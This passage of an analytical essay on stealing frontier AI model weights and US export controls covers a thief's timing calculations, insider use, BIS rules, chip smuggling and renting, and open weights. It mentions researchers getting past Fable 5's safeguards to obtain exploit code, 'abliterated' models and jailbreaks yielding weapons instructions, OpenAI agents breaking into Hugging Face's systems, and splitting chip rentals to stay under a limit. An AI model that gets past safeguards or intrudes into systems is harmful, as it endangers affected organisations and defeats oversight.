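| After three months | 6 months | 4.4 months | 2.5 months |
| After nine months | 18 months | 7 months | 1.4 months |

With a 10% monthly risk of losing access, the thief should wait for the best model, although it would lose access before then about three times in five. With a 25% risk, it should take the weights now. Waiting nine months is better than stealing at once only if the monthly risk is below about 18%. The example assumes that public models don't improve in the meantime. If they do, the thief gains less by waiting.

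Larch can therefore benefit from hunting for intruders even if it never stops a theft. The hunting makes access less reliable, which gives the thief a reason to settle for an earlier, weaker model. An announced security upgrade has a similar effect, because a thief who expects to lose access by a certain date has to act before then. WSL5 and OpenAI's automated researcher could both arrive around 2028. If WSL5 comes first, a state may have to steal a model that still needs people to direct it. The state has a reason to wait if the automated researcher will come first, and then to steal it quickly.

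The thief also has to know which model to wait for. Benchmark scores wouldn't help much, since Larch wouldn't publish them for a model it uses only internally. Staff messages could help, because employees might mention that a new model had finished training and that everyone wanted to use it. A spy service might therefore read Larch's staff messages for months, mainly to choose the right week to steal the weights.

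The state would have to be careful about using the same insider to pass on small secrets and later steal the model. Each secret has some value now but adds to the risk that Larch catches him before the model is ready. Suppose his reports gain the state half a month of progress every month and raise the monthly risk of his being caught from 10% to 15%. Over nine months they would bring in 4.5 months of progress if he were never caught, but only about 2.6 on average, allowing for the chance that he is. They would also reduce the average gain from the later theft from 7 months to 4.2, a loss of 2.8. In this example the state would do slightly better to use him only for the theft. If Larch's multiplier were going to reach only 4 instead of 5, the theft would be worth less and the reports would be worth the risk.

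## Can export controls stop a model, or a person who knows how to build one?

A spy who copies Larch's weights is already breaking the law, so another law against sending them abroad is unlikely to deter him. Export controls work mainly on people who intend to obey them. Larch might want to run its model in a Malaysian data centre, share it with a German partner, or let a newly hired Chinese engineer work on it. The US government can use export law to allow, refuse or attach conditions to transfers like these.

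### A chip, a file and a conversation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", so uploading a controlled file to a foreign server is an export, just as flying chips abroad is.

Sharing technology within the country can also count as an export. If Larch releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in its American office, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to her home country. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, letting her inspect the technology or telling her about it counts as a release. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes that permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals, so Larch could show a Chinese engineer with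 a green card something it would need a licence to show a Chinese colleague without one.

The law once came closer to covering how a person uses her own expertise. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) reproduces a version in which applying knowledge or experience gained in the United States to situations abroad counted as a release. The current definition of a release lists only inspection and exchanges. A researcher who goes home and explains a controlled technique to her new colleagues still needs a licence, but the law is harder to apply if she uses what she remembers without explaining it to anyone.

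eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology or software from the regulations if its owner has made it available to the public without restricting who may pass it on. SLAC's *Publicly Available* lists posting on a public website as one way to do this. Requiring a licence for material anyone can download wouldn't keep a foreign government from reading it, and would burden open research and raise free-speech problems. Oddly, this means Larch might need a licence to send a model's weights to one trusted partner abroad, but not to post them for the whole world.

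### The rule on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule, which included a control on the weights of advanced closed-weight models under a new category, 4E091. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a presumption that BIS would refuse licence applications.

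To see how much training that is, take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 100,000 such chips would take 29 days, and one with 10,000 would take more than nine months. The threshold therefore applied to only the largest training runs of the time.

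A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023, a company could match a January 2025 model with about a seventh of the computation by December 2026, and its model would need no licence. A distilled model could also fall below the threshold, because it needs less training than the model it was distilled from.

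Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not restrict open-weight models. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* reports that BIS extended its authority to some weights produced outside the United States. The rule also told American cloud companies to watch for foreign-owned customers who wanted to train an advanced model and take the weights away.

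Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS under the Trump administration began to withdraw it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). So nobody knows how well a licence requirement for weights would have worked.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

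A year later the Trump administration used export law against a particular model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

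A report about Fable 5's safeguards, not a theft, prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic repeated the test with less capable models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

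The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but never one this broad.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal positions in Commerce's order. Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the AI Diffusion rule had covered only model weights. It also treated letting a foreigner use the model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was before Congress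 at the time of the order, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Commerce let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports. Commerce did not concede in that wording that it had no right to impose the requirement.

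### The law in December 2026

BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the repeal was part of a new rule on renting chips. No export category specific to model weights has replaced 4E091. A transfer of weights can still be unlawful, since Commerce could send Larch a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and other controls depend on who will use an item and for what.

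Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies that can't import this technology from renting it in third countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it just by hiring a middleman.

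It can also apply to chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company. Data centres already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Congress was considering several further measures in early December.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
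|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of the most advanced chips to China and limit remote use of them | Due to be attached to the annual defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Same |
| Match Act | Tighten limits on selling chipmaking machines to China | Same |
| H.R. 8283 | Deter foreign companies from distilling American models | Pending |
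| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation | In committee |

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put the first three in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes a ban on chip sales lasting at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised draft that would make the ban permanent.

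The two distillation bills are further from becoming law. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports H.R. 8283 and also wants Chinese labs that distil American models added to the government's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the other bill would have NIST and industry first agree on a definition of a distillation attack.

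### What a licence can do

A licence requirement for weights would be most useful when Larch wants to run its model abroad. BIS could require the foreign data centre to meet WSL3, for example, or restrict which staff could access the machines. Without the requirement, Larch might choose a cheaper site with weaker security, because others would bear some of the harm from a theft. The requirement could also stop Larch from selling the weights to a foreign buyer or giving them to a subsidiary that another government could pressure.

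None of this helps once a thief has the file. BIS can fine Larch for an unlicensed transfer and punish companies that knowingly help the thief, but it can't tell which of a foreign intelligence service's computers hold copies or make the service delete them. Prosecutors can already charge an insider like Ding under trade-secret law, so an export charge would mainly add to his punishment.

Controls on using a model can block lawful customers, who give their real names, but can miss distillers, who have used thousands of false accounts. In June, lawful customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it couldn't tell them apart. A permanent rule would give companies time to build identity checks, but a distiller could still pay an American to open an account.

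### The encryption precedent

In the 1990s, the US government tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country by classing it as a munition. Such software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) records that encryption was moved to the Commerce Department's control list under an order of November 1996.

For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export only weak encryption, usually with 40-bit keys. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys, so computers trying a million per second would get through them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, and trying every 128-bit key at that speed would take far longer than the age of the universe. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to foreigners. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message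 from the weaker version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people soon copied it to other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The controls treated encryption software more strictly than other published software but didn't restrict printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

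American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors that could offer stronger encryption. Online shopping also needed encryption that criminals couldn't break. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000. BIS's *15 CFR 740.13* (2016) shows that a general exception later covered publicly available encryption source code.

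The controls had some effect. For years, many ordinary people outside the United States used the weak browser because it was the one they were offered, which presumably made their messages easier for intelligence agencies to read. But anyone who really wanted strong encryption could get it. A control on weights could similarly deny Larch's model to foreign businesses without stopping a foreign spy service from stealing it.

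Closed weights are much easier to contain than PGP was. Zimmermann wanted people to copy his program, which fitted on a floppy disk, whereas Larch wants to keep its weights secret, and its 2-terabyte file would fill about 1.4 million of those disks. Foreign programmers could also write their own strong encryption without any American code, because mathematicians had published the ideas behind it in the 1970s. Building a leading AI model from published ideas also requires paying for the training. The PGP precedent is therefore better evidence that open weights are hard to restrict than that closed ones are.

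### Chips as a second barrier

PGP ran on a home computer, but running 50,000 copies of Larch's researcher takes thousands of advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Even if thieves get past Larch's security, a shortage of chips can limit how many copies they run and how many of the copies' ideas they test.

By the earlier formula for research pace, a shortage of chips for experiments hurts the thief more than a shortage of chips for running copies. Suppose the thief has half the experiment compute that the leader had before AI began to help, and that stolen copies have raised its research labour a hundredfold. Its pace would then be 3.6. Chip controls that cut the number of copies to a fifth would lower the pace to 2.3, while controls that cut experiment compute to a fifth would lower it to 1.0. A thief with limited chips should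 therefore probably run fewer copies and save more chips for experiments.

Chips get past export controls in several ways. The Cipher Brief describes a Houston businessman who pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to run nearly 27,000 copies of a model if each chip ran five. The Cipher Brief also cites a report by The Information that smugglers supplied DeepSeek by setting up data centres in Southeast Asia, letting inspectors see them, then dismantling them and carrying the servers into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

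Smuggling on that scale might not be necessary if the government approves the sales. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending its H200s to China. At five copies per chip, the approved chips could have run nearly 4.4 million copies of the stolen model, so one licensing decision can matter far more than a smuggling ring.

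Renting chips was the largest gap before November, and the new rule closes only part of it. The rule allows up to 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's arithmetic speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips for about 3,750 copies without the provider needing a licence. H200s would be the better choice because they do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s but have much more memory, and memory often limits the number of agents.

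The limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and share their work. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, but copies of a finished model can work separately. A thief who rented 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres could run 35,000 copies while staying under the limit at every site. BIS might treat this as evasion, but it would first have to find out that the ten customers were connected. The rule is therefore likely to restrict the training of a new model more than the use of a stolen one.

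China can also make its own chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier. If each chip could run only two copies of Larch's model, together they could run more than a million. But the thief's engineers might have to adapt the model to different hardware, and most of the chips would already be doing other work.

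A former congressman argues in Townhall that chip controls encourage China to develop its own chips. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. Huawei's growth fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Even if he is right, controls may be worthwhile for a few years if a lead in AI research matters most during that time.

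Tracking chips could make smuggling harder. Nvidia said in late November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips. The Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory, though the Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Location data wouldn't show whether a chip was running a stolen model.

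### Limits on people

Deemed-export rules matter most to companies whose technology is in a category BIS controls, such as those that design advanced chips or chipmaking machines. These companies may need a licence before they can show certain designs to a foreign engineer. BIS has no comparable category for the techniques used to train language models, so Larch can usually discuss them with its foreign staff. If BIS created one, Larch might have to check who attends each research meeting.

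The June order gave a brief idea of the losses stricter rules could cause. Suppose a third of Larch's researchers are foreign nationals without green cards, and its model doubles the output of everyone who uses it. If Larch kept them on but had to bar them from using the model, its total output would fall by 17%. The loss would be larger with a better model, reaching 27% if the model multiplied output by five.

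Larch would also struggle to replace them. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, found that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Many of those educated in China may since have become permanent residents or citizens, whom the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. But stricter vetting could still deter students abroad from coming, and nobody has measured how many recruits AI companies lose this way.

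If the United States drives out a researcher, she may take her expertise to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date, then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missiles. He is an extreme example, but a government deciding whether to exclude a suspect researcher should consider where she will work next.

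China restricts people and technology too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither report described a published law. For technology, China has a formal list of what companies need permission to export, and in 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses.

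DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the reported limits on its staff can't be meant to protect those files. The limits suggest that somebody in China thinks the staff know things the weights don't reveal, or doesn't want a rival to hire them. Either reason would support the view that people remain valuable even when anyone can download the models.

A travel ban protects less if agents take over the research. A director who stays in Beijing can't be hired away, but a spy can still copy her company's logs and weights. In the United States, the deemed-export rule would also become harder to apply, because it was designed for conversations between people and inspections of equipment. A foreign employee who asks Larch's model how to fix a training run might receive a technique that no colleague had told her, and Larch might not know beforehand what the model's answer would contain. Commerce avoided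 this problem in June by treating any use of the model as a release, but that meant excluding the employee altogether.

With only 50 directors, Larch could more easily fill every post with people who don't need a licence. But if a good director is worth as much as in the earlier example, Larch could lose far more by turning down the best candidate because of her citizenship than it does today by losing one researcher.

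### If comparable weights are public

An export control on closed weights achieves little if a foreign rival can legally download a model that is just as good. In early 2026, open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones on average. The Cipher Brief reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later claimed that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. If he was right, an export licence requirement could have protected only models that those companies hadn't released.

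In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the companies accepted the models had "real and distinct risks", but argued that openness lets more people find and fix flaws and gives defenders tools as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face had just used open-weight models to analyse a break-in to its systems by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked its attempts.

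Many of the signatories would benefit from open weights, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and a cloud company can rent them out. Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, didn't sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite was at least as likely.

Safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove. CBS found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. Mindgard, which sells AI security, used prompts to get Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Such attacks can work on closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can see the requests and close the account.

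US policy has so far concentrated on closed models. In August the White House presented a voluntary scheme for the government to review advanced models before release, but it left out open-weight models. Tech Brew suggests one reason is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, which makes reviewing them rather pointless. That is a good reason not to rely on the safeguards, but the government could still test what a model can do without them before release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill that would make government reviews compulsory for the most powerful models.

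The US government could restrict what American companies publish, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to MeriTalk, the China FIREWALL Act would keep those models off federal government devices and out of software that agencies buy, but it wouldn't stop a rival elsewhere from using them. A ban on American open weights might therefore leave foreign researchers with slightly worse free models and make more of those researchers depend on Chinese developers.

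Opponents of open weights can reply that a four-month delay is still useful, particularly if the model could help build its own successor. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, as the American agencies allege, better defences against it would also slow their open-weight releases, and controls on closed weights would then protect a longer lead. But if one of those developers builds an automated researcher and publishes the weights, anyone with the chips to run it will have one without stealing Larch's.
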